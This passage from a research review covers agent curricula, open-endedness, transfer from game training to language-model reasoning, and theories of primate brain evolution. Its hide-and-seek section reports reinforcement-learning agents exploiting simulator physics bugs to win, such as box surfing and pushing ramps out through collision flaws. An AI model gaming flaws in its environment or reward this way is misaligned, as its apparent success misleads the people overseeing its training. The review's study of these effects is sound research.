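where $R_{\max}$ is the highest return the agent has ever had on the level, $V(o_t)$ is the return it forecasts from its observation at step $t$, and $T$ is the length of the episode. The estimate is only as good as the forecasts. If an agent always earns 0.9 on a level but forecasts 0.5, the estimated regret is 0.4, although the agent may have nothing left to learn there.

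*No Regrets* checked two such estimates on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot task, spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved. MaxMC was slightly related to the success rate $p$ but unrelated to learnability, measured as $p(1-p)$. The other estimate was weakly related to learnability but so noisy that it also gave high scores to levels the agent had already mastered. This is probably because the robot sees only what its range sensors detect, so its forecasts are poor.

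The proposed replacement, Sampling for Learnability, uses no forecasts. By default it runs the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest $p(1-p)$, and trains on an even mix of those and new random levels. It repeats the selection after every 50 rounds of training. To compare methods, the experimenters generated 10,000 random but solvable levels, found the ones on which each method's agent did worst, and ran the agent on those again. Sampling for Learnability did better on these worst cases than the regret-based methods in the robot task and in two kinds of grid world. When one robot trained alone, the gain was in reliability, since the methods were about equal on average over all levels.

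When the experimenters knew exactly which levels were solvable, they could train on something very close to true regret, and it worked about as well as learnability. They did not test PAIRED's comparison of two solvers, so the criticism applies to the estimates that replaced it. Selecting by learnability requires tasks that an agent clearly passes or fails and whose outcome doesn't depend on chance. It also takes extra attempts to measure each success rate, and it can choose only among levels that a random generator produces.

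### Language models that write tasks

A random generator can place blocks, but it can't write a believable customer request. Language models can write tasks of this kind, as they did for *Agent-World*. Developers can control the difficulty by running a solver on the tasks and counting how often it succeeds.

*General Agent* (2026), released in May by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes a collection of 4,504 such tasks. One model, the synthesizer, invents a setting, such as a day spa, and writes a database, tools for reading and changing it, a customer's request, a correct solution, and a program that checks whether the request has been met. An automatic test confirms that the check fails on the original database and passes after the correct solution is applied. Another model then attempts the task 20 times. The synthesizer revises the task until the success rate falls in the intended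 range, then builds a harder task from it.

Each setting has up to five levels of difficulty, with target success rates from at least 80% at the easiest level to at most 20% at the hardest. To make a task harder, the synthesizer can add conditions, enlarge the database, supply useless tools or misspell the request. At the hardest level of the day spa setting, a pregnant customer wants a massage with soft pressure. The database contains a "Prenatal Massage" with medium pressure and a couples massage with light pressure. The model GLM-5.1 succeeded in only 22% of attempts, and in most of its failures it booked the prenatal massage because of the name.

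The collection's difficulty was calibrated for GPT-5-mini, a fairly weak solver. Across all settings, GPT-5-mini succeeds on about 25% of attempts at the hardest level, while GLM-5.1 succeeds on 79% and almost always solves half of the tasks at that level. Prime Intellect accepts that GLM-5.1 has little left to learn from the collection. The tasks were written before any training and do not yet change as a learner improves, although the company calls the environment self-evolving.

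The training results are early but encouraging. Reinforcement learning on these tasks raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's average reward on those same tasks from 30% to about 70%. In a separate experiment, Prime Intellect trained a model to imitate 4,417 of GLM-5.1's recorded attempts, which raised its score on an existing test of function calling from 18.9% to 52.3%, and on a harder test with real tools from 0.6% to 12.1%. The model had no previous training in following instructions or using tools, so part of the gain may come from learning the format. Because the model imitated a stronger one, the experiment also doesn't show what a model would learn by working out the tasks alone.

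Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, tested whether model-written tasks add anything to a large supply of real ones. A teacher model writes a programming problem, and a student model attempts it 32 times. The teacher then uses the success rate and examples of the student's answers to make the problem harder or easier, for six rounds in all. In one example, the student first had to count the combinations of dice that add up to a total, and it succeeded 87.5% of the time. The teacher then limited the number of dice, and the success rate fell to 25%.

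Increasing the number of real problems from 25,000 to 81,000 gave little benefit to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on them alone. Adding 20,000 written problems to the original 25,000 improved programming scores in all three models tested, with no increase in total training, and gave better results than the 81,000 real problems on most programming measures. Two of the three models also improved at mathematics, although the training problems included none. This suggests that the kind of problem mattered more than the quantity. Easy variants of a hard problem may help because they share its core, whereas easy and hard problems from a real contest may be unrelated.

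Too many easy problems can do harm, however. Sancaktar and colleagues point out that a model's answers become less varied during reinforcement learning. A model that spends a long time on easy problems may no longer try enough different approaches to solve a hard one.

This system also uses a stand-in for the model in training to set the difficulty. The stand-in is the teacher itself, told to reason less. Sancaktar and colleagues expect better results from using the actual learner. They also warn that the teacher's ability limits how far the process can go. Earlier work that trained the teacher along with the student gained little from doing so.

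### Other learners as the curriculum

A designer can let other learners create new problems instead of writing them. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) begins with a one-player version of Go, in which the player places black stones to surround as much of the board as possible. Once the player discovers that the best solution is to put stones all along the edge, there is nothing more to learn. If a second player takes alternate turns placing white stones, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years. Nearly all the added difficulty comes from the opponent, since the board and stones have barely changed.

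"Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction" calls the shortage of good environments the "problem problem". Researchers have to build each new world by hand, and an agent can become only as clever as those worlds require. The paper argues that in nature, organisms created new challenges for one another. Early photosynthesising organisms added oxygen to the air, and later organisms evolved to depend on it. Some theories of human intelligence hold that the difficulty of outwitting other people played a similar role.

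Leibo and colleagues define an autocurriculum as a sequence of challenges that arises because the learners keep adapting to each other. When one player changes strategy, the other player's best response can change too, so a policy that had been good enough starts to lose. This also changes the second player's loss landscape, and a local minimum where it was stuck may disappear. The learner explores new situations simply by trying to score well in a changing game.

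Besides competition, the need to keep a group working can produce such challenges, because each solution its members find can create a new difficulty. But most experiments have used competition, partly because a single score can serve for both sides.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's best-known experiment of this kind. One to three hiders and one to three seekers play in a simulated space with randomly placed walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The seekers can't move for the first 40% of each game. After that, at every step, the hiders get +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. An agent also loses 10 points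 for straying too far outside the play area. Agents get no direct reward for touching a box or a ramp.

The agents went through six stages:

| Games played, roughly | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there before building |
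| 380 million | Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes they aren't using before they build |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last, so box riding, which they call surfing, surprised them. It works because an agent in the simulator can push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, so a box it holds beneath it moves too, which couldn't happen with a real box. OpenAI's blog post about the experiment shows other tricks of this kind. Some hiders used flaws in how the simulator handles collisions to push the ramps out of the play area, and some seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and shot into the air.

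Designers should expect these tricks, because competition rewards anything that beats the opponent, whether that is a clever use of a ramp or an exploit of a flaw in the physics. The surfing also worked as a curriculum, since it forced the hiders to learn a new defence, but some of what both sides learned depended on physics that doesn't exist in the real world.

Competition produced the full progression only with a great deal of practice and a varied environment. At the default settings, reaching the fourth stage took 132 million games, or 34 hours on OpenAI's computers. Training with much smaller batches of experience per update never reached it. When Baker and colleagues reduced the random variation in the environment, fewer stages appeared, and the hiders sometimes settled for cruder strategies.

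The scores did little to show the agents' progress. One side's gain is the other's loss, so both can improve greatly while the average score stays the same. The hiders' score kept falling after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock them all. Baker and colleagues instead tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked.

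Baker and colleagues also trained the agents further on separate tests in the same simulator, covering abilities such as navigation, construction and keeping track of hidden objects. On a number of these tests, agents that had played hide-and-seek learned faster or finished with higher scores than agents that started from scratch or had trained by exploring out of curiosity, though the differences were not large. They suspect that the skills were too entangled to isolate the useful ones through further training. For example, an agent that learned to move boxes while watching for a seeker may not easily separate the two skills.

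### Going round in circles

An autocurriculum may also stop improving the learners, even though it keeps giving them new challenges. Leibo and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. If my opponent always plays rock, I learn to play paper. My opponent then learns scissors, I learn rock, and after a few more changes we are back where we began, neither of us a better player.

The same can happen in richer games if a learner forgets how to beat strategies that have gone out of use, because an old strategy can then return and win. The usual precaution is to train against a large and varied set of earlier opponents as well as the latest one, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar's league. This helps prevent forgetting, but the opponents may still fail to expose a weakness, as KataGo's training opponents did with its weakness involving rings of stones.

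Clune argues that no amount of self-play at football or Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry, because only the opponent changes. His own preferred method, POET, has a similar limitation. It changes the terrain only by adjusting a few numbers for gaps, stumps, steps and roughness, each with a maximum, so it can't produce a door, a swimming pool or a game of chess. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, calls the original a step towards algorithms that endlessly invent and solve new problems, but says the original still struggled with some of the field's old difficulties.

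### What would count as open-ended

Researchers who work on such algorithms reply that these limits belong to particular simulators, and that a better process could keep producing new challenges indefinitely. To make that claim testable, Edward Hughes, Michael Dennis and their co-authors proposed a definition of open-endedness in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). In their definition, an observer watches a system produce a sequence of items, such as levels, strategies or scientific papers. After seeing the first $t$ items, the observer tries to predict item $T$, with an expected error of $\ell(t,T)$. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable.

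Novelty means that, whatever the observer has seen so far, items further ahead eventually become harder to predict:

$$\text{for all } t<T \text{ there is a } T'>T \text{ with } \ell(t,T')>\ell(t,T)$$

Learnability means that seeing more of the sequence makes any later item easier to predict:

$$\ell(t',T)<\ell(t,T)\quad\text{for all } t<t'<T$$

An endless supply of lever rooms is not open-ended by this definition. If the walls are blank and the codes are random, every code carries 20 bits of surprise no matter how many the observer has seen, so the observer can't learn anything and its prediction errors don't grow. If marks on the wall spell out the codes, the observer can learn the script, but after that no room surprises it. To be open-ended, the rooms would have to keep changing in ways the observer could not have predicted at the start but could understand after watching long enough.

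The result depends on the observer. An observer with a small memory may keep finding a sequence surprising long after a more capable one would have worked it out. Hughes and his co-authors regard the definition as objective once the observer is fixed, and suggest that people or language models could judge novelty and learnability in practice. They leave open whether all reasonable observers would agree.

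A process can meet this definition of open-endedness and still be confined to one domain because, as they acknowledge, novelty and learnability don't guarantee coverage. A Go program that kept finding new and instructive ways to play could be open-ended for a human observer for a very long time while playing only Go. Whether a process also reaches driving or poetry depends on which environments the generator can make and what determines which ones it makes.

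Clune's answer was a generator that could in principle produce any learning environment, which he called Darwin Complete. His group trained a neural network to generate data that would teach a second network to recognise handwritten digits. The second network learned four times faster than from real digits, although people would not have recognised anything in the generated data. But that generator had a fixed target, and Clune warned that without one the space of all possible environments may be too large to search. He suggested limiting it to worlds with physics similar to ours.

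Language models may offer a practical compromise. They can write environments as computer programs, which rules out very little, and their training on human text steers them towards situations people care about. So far, developers have limited what the models write in other ways, mainly to keep the results easy to check. Prime Intellect's collection has 1,040 settings and more than 8,000 tools, but in all of them the agent succeeds by calling functions that read and change a database. Settings as different as a spa and an airfield may therefore pose much the same problem to the model in training.

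## Whether skill learned in games carries over

The most direct test of whether games teach anything general is to train on games and then measure performance on other tasks. Psychologists have run such experiments on people, and since 2025 several groups have run them on language models.

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, between closely related skills, from far transfer, between loosely related ones. Studying algebra to get better at geometry is an example of near transfer, and studying it to get better at Chinese is an example of far transfer (Gobet and Sala, 2022, *Cognitive Training*).

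### Chess lessons

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that chess players outscore non-players on tests of overall cognitive ability by about half a standard deviation, or about 7.5 points on an IQ scale. Stronger players also tend to score higher than weaker ones. But clever people may be more likely to take up chess and do well at it, so finding out whether chess improves cognitive ability requires experiments in which researchers teach chess to some children and not to others.

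When Sala and Gobet pooled experiments on teaching children chess, the lessons appeared to raise scores by an average of 0.34 standard deviations, with gains of 0.38 in mathematics and 0.25 in literacy. However, nearly all the experiments compared the chess players with children who got nothing new. The chess players may have done better because they were excited by a new activity or expected it to help. An active control group gets a different new activity, so both groups have those advantages.

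Sala and Gobet found only one chess experiment with an active control group, and its effect was 0.10 standard deviations. They had far more data on music lessons, where the effect was 0.25 against passive groups and 0.03 against active ones. For exercises in working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time, the corresponding effects were 0.18 and 0.05. Even against active controls, though, children who practised working memory showed near transfer, improving on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations.

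*Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* reports two further experiments with active controls. In the larger one, some children had 25 hours of chess lessons while others learned draughts, and the groups did not differ significantly in mathematics afterwards.

Gobet and Sala later combined meta-analyses of working-memory training, music, chess, video games and video games that involve exercise. In comparisons with active control groups, corrected for unpublished results, every estimate of far transfer fell between −0.03 and 0.02 standard deviations. The chess estimate rests on only three samples, compared with 34 for action video games and 70 for working memory.

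Some researchers disagree. Au and colleagues argued that the type of control group makes no meaningful difference. Gobet and Sala reply that this analysis counted some studies more than once and mixed near transfer with far transfer. They are defending their own meta-analyses, but others have accepted their findings. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer*, a review of training for athletes, treats their result as the current state of knowledge.

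Chess expertise depends heavily on recognising tens of thousands of meaningful arrangements of pieces, and this knowledge has little use away from the board. This fits an old theory that skills transfer to the extent that two activities share elements. It also means that narrow chess skill is less peculiar to machines than it may seem. The evidence suggests that a grandmaster's other abilities did not come from chess.

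### School

Schooling does seem to raise scores on a wide range of cognitive tests. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates from data on more than 600,000 people and found gains of roughly 1 to 5 IQ points for each additional year of schooling. The gains lasted into old age and appeared in every broad category of ability they examined.

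Intelligent children also tend to stay at school longer, so Ritchie and Tucker-Drob used only studies that try to separate cause from selection. There were three kinds:

- Some studies use the cut-off date for starting school. Two children born a few weeks apart can differ by a whole year of schooling.
- Some use changes in the law. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different places, and an extra year added about 3.7 points to young men's scores when they entered military service.
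- Some compare people who had the same test score in childhood but went on to have different amounts of education.

*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives separate estimates of 5.23 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.06 for an extra year of basic education, and 1.20 for a year of higher education. It casts doubt on the last figure because a single childhood test measures ability imperfectly, so among children with the same score, those who later go to university may already be somewhat more able.

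*Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used a different method, based on genetic differences associated with education, and also found a benefit. It estimated a gain of 0.16 standard deviations, or about 2.4 IQ points, per year of education.

A higher IQ score can still come from a collection of separate improvements. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* studied people who took an intelligence test at age 11 and ten different tests at age 70. Education was linked to better performance in particular skills, but not to the general factor that the tests had in common. School may therefore train many skills without training one general ability.

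These studies don't separate the effects of different parts of schooling, so why school works better than chess is a matter of interpretation. School covers many subjects and teaches skills, such as reading and arithmetic, that are useful in most of them. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* adds that school may demand more memory and reasoning than the usual alternatives, such as having a job. Some intelligence tests also resemble schoolwork. And a year of school involves many hundreds of hours of lessons, compared with 25 hours in the chess experiment, so some of the difference may come from the amount of teaching, but nobody has tested this by teaching children chess all day for a year.

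### A hundred games for a small language model

Creus Castanyer and colleagues, whose text version of Craftax appeared earlier, ran the most thorough recent experiment with a language model. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, on 100 games, including mazes, dungeon puzzles and arcade games. They then gave it three attempts at each of 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a library of programs that generate puzzles in areas such as algebra, geometry and graphs. They also tested it on competition mathematics and on SWE-bench, which requires fixing faults in real software.

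| Test | Before (%) | After games (%) | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | 56.0 | 63.5 | +6.6 to +8.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 78.6 | 78.4 | −2.5 to +2.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 9.6 | 7.2 | −4.8 to 0.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro (576 tasks) | 8.0 | 8.9 | −1.6 to +3.3 |

A copy of the model trained by the same method on mathematics scored 62.3% on Reasoning Gym, and a copy trained on programming problems scored 59.0%. Training on games was therefore slightly better than training on mathematics for this test, but it did not measurably improve performance on competition mathematics or software.

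Similarity to the training games can't fully explain the model's improvement on Reasoning Gym, although some of the problems are themselves games and others use grids like those the model saw in training. With answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, the model's score rose from 48.5% to 58.1% on the kinds of problem that weren't games, and from 65% to 77% on algebra.

A more mundane explanation is that the model learned to finish its answers. In the main test, answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long. Before training, 22.6% of them reached the limit and broke off, compared with 6.5% afterwards. If we count every broken-off answer as wrong, the model got 72% of its finished answers right before training and 68% after. This doesn't mean that its reasoning got worse, because the answers it had previously failed to finish were probably to harder problems. But it could have made the entire gain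 by finishing 16% more of its answers and getting just under half of those right. (The calculation is rough, since the scoring program could sometimes find a correct answer in a broken-off response.)

The training settings make this explanation more plausible. The games allowed the model only 4,096 tokens per move, which encouraged it to learn to decide quickly. The competition mathematics test allowed up to 65,500 tokens per answer, and the gain disappeared there. However, doubling the limit on Reasoning Gym from about 16,000 tokens to 32,768 raised the untrained model's score by less than two points. Many of its unfinished answers probably wouldn't have reached a conclusion even with more tokens, so the trained model must have learned something about how to reach one.

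Game training's small lead over mathematics training is less certain. Each kind of training was run only once, and the published intervals don't cover the variation between runs. Mathematics training also did better when answers were limited to about 2,000 or 8,000 tokens. At the longest limit, the mathematics-trained model solved 74.7% of problems at least once in three attempts, and the game-trained model solved 74.2%.

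The 100 games also kept producing new situations, while mathematics training used 100 fixed problems, 32 per update, so each problem repeated about every three updates. The advantage of training on games may therefore have come mostly from seeing new problems. A fairer comparison would use a program that keeps generating new mathematics problems.

Reasoning Gym (Stojanovski et al., 2025) also tested transfer. A small model trained on some kinds of puzzle improved on other kinds in the same category, and often in other categories too. For example, practice on algorithmic puzzles helped with algebra and geometry. In experiments with Gym-V, a collection of picture-based environments, training on a broad mix of categories transferred widely, whereas narrow training could lower scores in other categories. Those lower scores are consistent with the earlier evidence that environments can pull a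 model's parameters in opposite directions.

### Snake and a rotation puzzle

*Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which reads images as well as text, on two games. One was a two-player version of Snake, in which each player steers a growing snake towards apples. In the other, the model saw an object before and after a turn and had to judge whether it had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The model saw no worked mathematics during this training, yet it improved on tests of mathematics with pictures. On average across three such tests, it gained more than a model trained on many mathematics problems.

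Snake helped more with questions about coordinates, while the rotation puzzle helped more with questions about angles and lengths. This difference is some evidence that the content of the games mattered, since a general improvement in answering questions wouldn't obviously produce it.

However, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o write mathematical advice on how to think about each game, such as finding the nearest apple by calculating distances along the grid. They report that this advice helped the training carry over to mathematics. The model was therefore practising a kind of coordinate geometry while playing Snake, so the game and the mathematics had more in common than it might seem.

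The model's total score on seven Atari games it hadn't trained on rose from 1,253 to 2,251. Ms. Pac-Man accounts for 700 of the 998 extra points. The score in Breakout fell from 9 to 0, and in Pong it stayed at −26.

### Self-play at noughts and crosses

In both of those experiments, the designers chose the difficulty. *SPIRAL* (2025) instead used self-play, in which one language model plays both sides of simple text games and learns only from who wins. *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) built on *SPIRAL* and used the same three games: noughts and crosses, a very small version of poker, and a trading game.

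Feng and colleagues worried that a model could learn to win with rules of thumb that are useless elsewhere, such as "a king beats a queen". They wanted to reinforce reasoning that would work in other settings, such as listing the cases and calculating an expected value. So they had GPT-4 read the games and score the reasoning, then changed the value that training assigns to each game:

$$A_{\text{new}}=A_{\text{game}}\cdot\varphi+0.2\,\psi$$

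$A_{\text{game}}$ is the result of the game compared with the model's usual result. $\varphi$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract and well structured the reasoning is. $\psi$ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays coherent during the game.

Qwen3-4B-Base, which was pretrained but not trained to follow instructions, was tested on nine sets of questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. The averages below give each set equal weight. The last two columns show the number of problems solved in two mathematics competitions.

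| Training | Average of nine tests (%) | AIME 2024, out of 30 | AMC 2023, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | 3 | 20 |
| *SPIRAL*, repeated by Feng and colleagues | 41.9 | 3 | 18 |
| *STRATAGEM*, noughts and crosses | 44.9 | 4 | 21 |
| *STRATAGEM*, poker | 45.9 | 4 | 23 |
| *STRATAGEM*, trading | 44.6 | 3 | 21 |
| *STRATAGEM*, all three games | 47.2 | 6 | 24 |

Feng and colleagues emphasise that their method doubled the score on AIME 2024, but that meant solving just three more problems. The averages are more informative. Training on three games worked better than training on one, but even the least useful single game gave about three quarters of the improvement that all three gave together.

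The improvement over *SPIRAL* can't be attributed to the games alone, because GPT-4 is also part of the environment. GPT-4 is instructed to judge whether the reasoning would apply to fields such as mathematics and coding, so the model is rewarded for reasoning in a way that GPT-4 associates with mathematics. The model can even be rewarded for losing. If a loss counts as −1, $\varphi$ is 0.15 and $\psi$ is 1, the new value is −0.15 + 0.2 = 0.05, and training makes the losing play slightly more probable.

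*SPIRAL* doesn't have this complication, and its five-point gain is harder to dismiss. Some of the gain may still come from learning a format. The prompts for the games and the mathematics tests both tell the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, and a model without instruction training may often fail to do so. But the score on a programming test, which doesn't use the box, also rose, from 67.9% to 77.4%.

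### Drawing out an ability and acquiring one

Practising noughts and crosses with the *STRATAGEM* method raised the model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 30.6% to 36.9%. The game has only a few thousand possible positions and teaches no science, so the model must have got better at using what it had learned in pretraining.

Training elicits an ability if the model already had it but seldom used it, and the model acquires an ability if it could not do the thing before. One way to tell them apart is to give the untrained model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

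$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Training that raises its success rate to 60% makes it far more reliable at something it could already do. Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The trained models they tested did better on one attempt, but the original models solved as many problems or more when given enough attempts.

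The distinction is one of degree. A language model gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so with unlimited attempts it could already solve any problem. A random agent could open the dark lever room in the same sense. But if training raises the chance of success from one in a billion to one in two, it would be unreasonable to say that the ability was there all along.

Some models improve even when the reward is random, which is evidence for elicitation. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems but rewarded its answers at random. The model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when the rewards were correct.

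Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to the clipping rule in Group Relative Policy Optimization, which limits how far one update can move the policy. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, and without this rule their effects would be expected to cancel out. If the rule stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value, a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the limit, which would be 1.08, while a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. Clipping therefore restrains random upward pushes on unlikely tokens but not on likely ones, and over many updates the model does more of what it already tended to do.

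The model often wrote computer code as part of its reasoning, without running it, and its answers were more accurate when they included code. Random rewards increased the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. Models from the Llama and OLMo families mostly didn't benefit from random rewards, presumably because they had no similarly useful habit to strengthen.

Memorised test problems may also have contributed. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed more than half of them word for word. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the model improved reliably with correct rewards but not with random ones.

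All three game experiments described above used Qwen models, though not this one. Their gains may also have come from strengthening old habits. The random-reward result doesn't prove this, but it means the experiments need a control in which the same model trains on the same games with random rewards, then takes the same tests. This control would serve the same purpose as draughts in the chess experiment, since both models would get the same amount of practice in the same format, but only the one with real rewards could learn what wins.

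Some evidence suggests that the content of training matters too. In the experiment with 100 games, the same training method worked considerably better with games than with programming problems. The different effects of Snake and the rotation puzzle also suggest that training did more than strengthen one general habit. But different games could be drawing out different abilities that the model already had from pretraining, so neither result shows that it learned anything new.

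Elicitation may be enough for a company that wants a better model. But it is much weaker evidence that a simulated world can produce general intelligence, because most of the model's ability came from human text.

### What a run from scratch would have to show

A cleaner test would start with random parameters and train a network only in games, with no human text. Such a network couldn't take the Reasoning Gym test, because it wouldn't be able to read the questions. Researchers would instead have to measure how much practice it needs to learn an unfamiliar task:

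$$\text{Saving}=1-\frac{N_{\text{games}}}{N_{\text{new}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{games}}$ is the number of training examples that the game-trained network needs to reach a set score, and $N_{\text{new}}$ is the number that a new network needs. If these are 10,000 and 40,000, training on games has reduced the number of examples needed by 75%. A negative result would mean that the game-trained network needed more examples than the new one.

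OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment tested on a small scale whether skill carries over, and practice at the game gave a modest advantage on some tasks. DeepMind's XLand agents, which also learned without human text, handled many new games. But in both cases the new tasks used the same simulator, objects and movements as the training. A harder test would use tasks with different rules and a different kind of observation, such as predicting text or proving theorems, chosen by someone who hadn't seen the training games.

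Researchers would still need comparison groups to interpret faster learning on those tasks, because almost any training might leave a network's parameters easier to adjust than random ones. One group of networks should play the same games with random rewards, and another should train on a single game with the same amount of computing power. There would be good evidence that the networks had learned something general from the games if those trained on many games learned faster than both groups over several independent runs, and if the speedup grew as researchers added more kinds of game.

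## What made intelligence pay in evolution

Our ancestors' environment is the only one known to have produced general intelligence without a designer. Most animals there never became generally intelligent, and for many of them the drawbacks would have outweighed the benefits. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out that a more intelligent animal often needs more energy and takes longer to mature. In a very deadly environment, it may not live long enough to use what it learns.

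The human brain tripled in size over about four million years and now weighs around 1.3 kilograms. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud et al., 2022) puts its share of the body's resting energy use at about 20% in adults and 66% at its peak in childhood. Something in our ancestors' lives must have made such a large brain worth the energy, and researchers have proposed four main candidates.

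### Food, company, culture and know-how

According to some ecological hypotheses, intelligence evolved because it helped animals get food. Leaves are nearly everywhere, but a fruit-eater has to remember which trees bear fruit and when, and often has to get through a tough skin. According to others, intelligence helped animals cope with a changing climate. If lakes and forests come and go every few thousand years, fixed habits stop working, and an animal that can adjust has an advantage. The evidence for the climate hypothesis is modest. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (2015) reports that skull capacity in our lineage is correlated with variable and harsh climates, but that population density matters much more.

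Social hypotheses attribute intelligence to the demands of dealing with other members of the species, who react to what an animal does, unlike fruit trees. A group of $n$ animals has $n(n-1)/2$ relationships to keep track of, or 10 for five animals and 1,225 for fifty. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten's book *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988) emphasised deception and shifting alliances. If cheats get better at cheating, their victims gain from getting better at noticing, so the problem keeps growing, as in an autocurriculum. The best-known evidence is Robin Dunbar's 1992 finding, across 38 genera of primates, that larger groups go with a larger neocortex (the brain's outer layer) relative to the rest of the brain. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, propose that predators drove primates into larger groups, that larger groups required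 more thought, and that the search for food mainly limited how large a brain an animal could sustain.

According to cultural hypotheses, natural selection favored big brains because they can store what other people have already worked out. Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) gives the example of the explorers Burke and Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. Local people lived partly on a fern called nardoo, which is poisonous unless properly prepared. The explorers ate it without the full preparation and wasted away. They had normal human brains and a strong incentive, but they lacked a recipe that no one could easily work out in one lifetime.

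*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models a feedback loop in which more knowledge in the population makes a larger brain more useful, and larger brains preserve more knowledge. The loop is hard to start because copying others helps little when they know little. In the model, only a narrow range of conditions leads to runaway growth like that seen in humans.

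The remaining candidate is the cognitive niche, which John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed in 1987 and Steven Pinker developed in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010). Plants and prey defend themselves with poisons, shells and speed, but these defences improve only over many generations. An animal that reasons about cause and effect can invent a trap or a way of cooking within its own lifetime, before those species can evolve a response. Language makes the invention more valuable, because the inventor can trade the knowledge and still keep it. Pinker argues that intelligence, sociality and language therefore evolved together, each raising the value of the others. His account explains a lot, but it is hard to test because nearly every human trait fits it.

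A designer would build a different simulation for each hypothesis about why intelligence evolved: scattered resources, cunning rivals, knowledgeable neighbours, or mechanisms that reward experiment. Knowing which of these mattered most in evolution would help the designer choose among them.

### Diet against group size

The social hypothesis was the leading one for about twenty years. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, Alex DeCasien recounts that she began to doubt it as a doctoral student, after finding two studies that claimed to support it with conflicting results. One found the largest brains in monogamous primates, and the other found them in species where both sexes have several mates. The two studies had used different species.

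DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, repeated the comparison with more than 140 species, over three times as many as earlier work. After controlling for body size and the similarity between related species, they found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. Adding group size, social system or mating system did not improve predictions of brain size.

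Fruit could have this effect in two ways. Finding it may demand more thought, which would create a need for intelligence, or eating it may simply supply the energy for a larger brain without creating that need. DeCasien mentions both, but the comparison can't distinguish between them.

Grabowski and colleagues argue that the statistical method behind most of these studies is unsuitable because it assumes that brains adapt immediately to a change in diet or social life. Their own method allows for a delay and accounts for how a species' ancestors lived. Across 128 species, both diet and mating system helped predict brain size, and together with group size they explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not. Group size had a slightly negative effect, which came from lemurs and their relatives. Grabowski and colleagues also suggest that fruit-eaters may have larger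 brains than leaf-eaters only because leaf-eaters' brains shrank, which freed energy for the large guts they need to digest their food.

Later studies have not settled whether diet or social life better explains brain size. *Why big brains?* (2021) finds diet in all its best models of primate brains, with some support for sociality, but in carnivores only ecology seems to matter. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 published analyses and found that the answer depends on how the brain is measured. Social life is associated with absolute brain size and measures of the neocortex, while diet is associated with brain size relative to the body.

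A more basic limitation of all these studies is that at most one of the well over a hundred species they compare has general intelligence. Whatever gave spider monkeys larger brains than howler monkeys may therefore not be what led to the human ability to do mathematics.

### A model that grows a human brain

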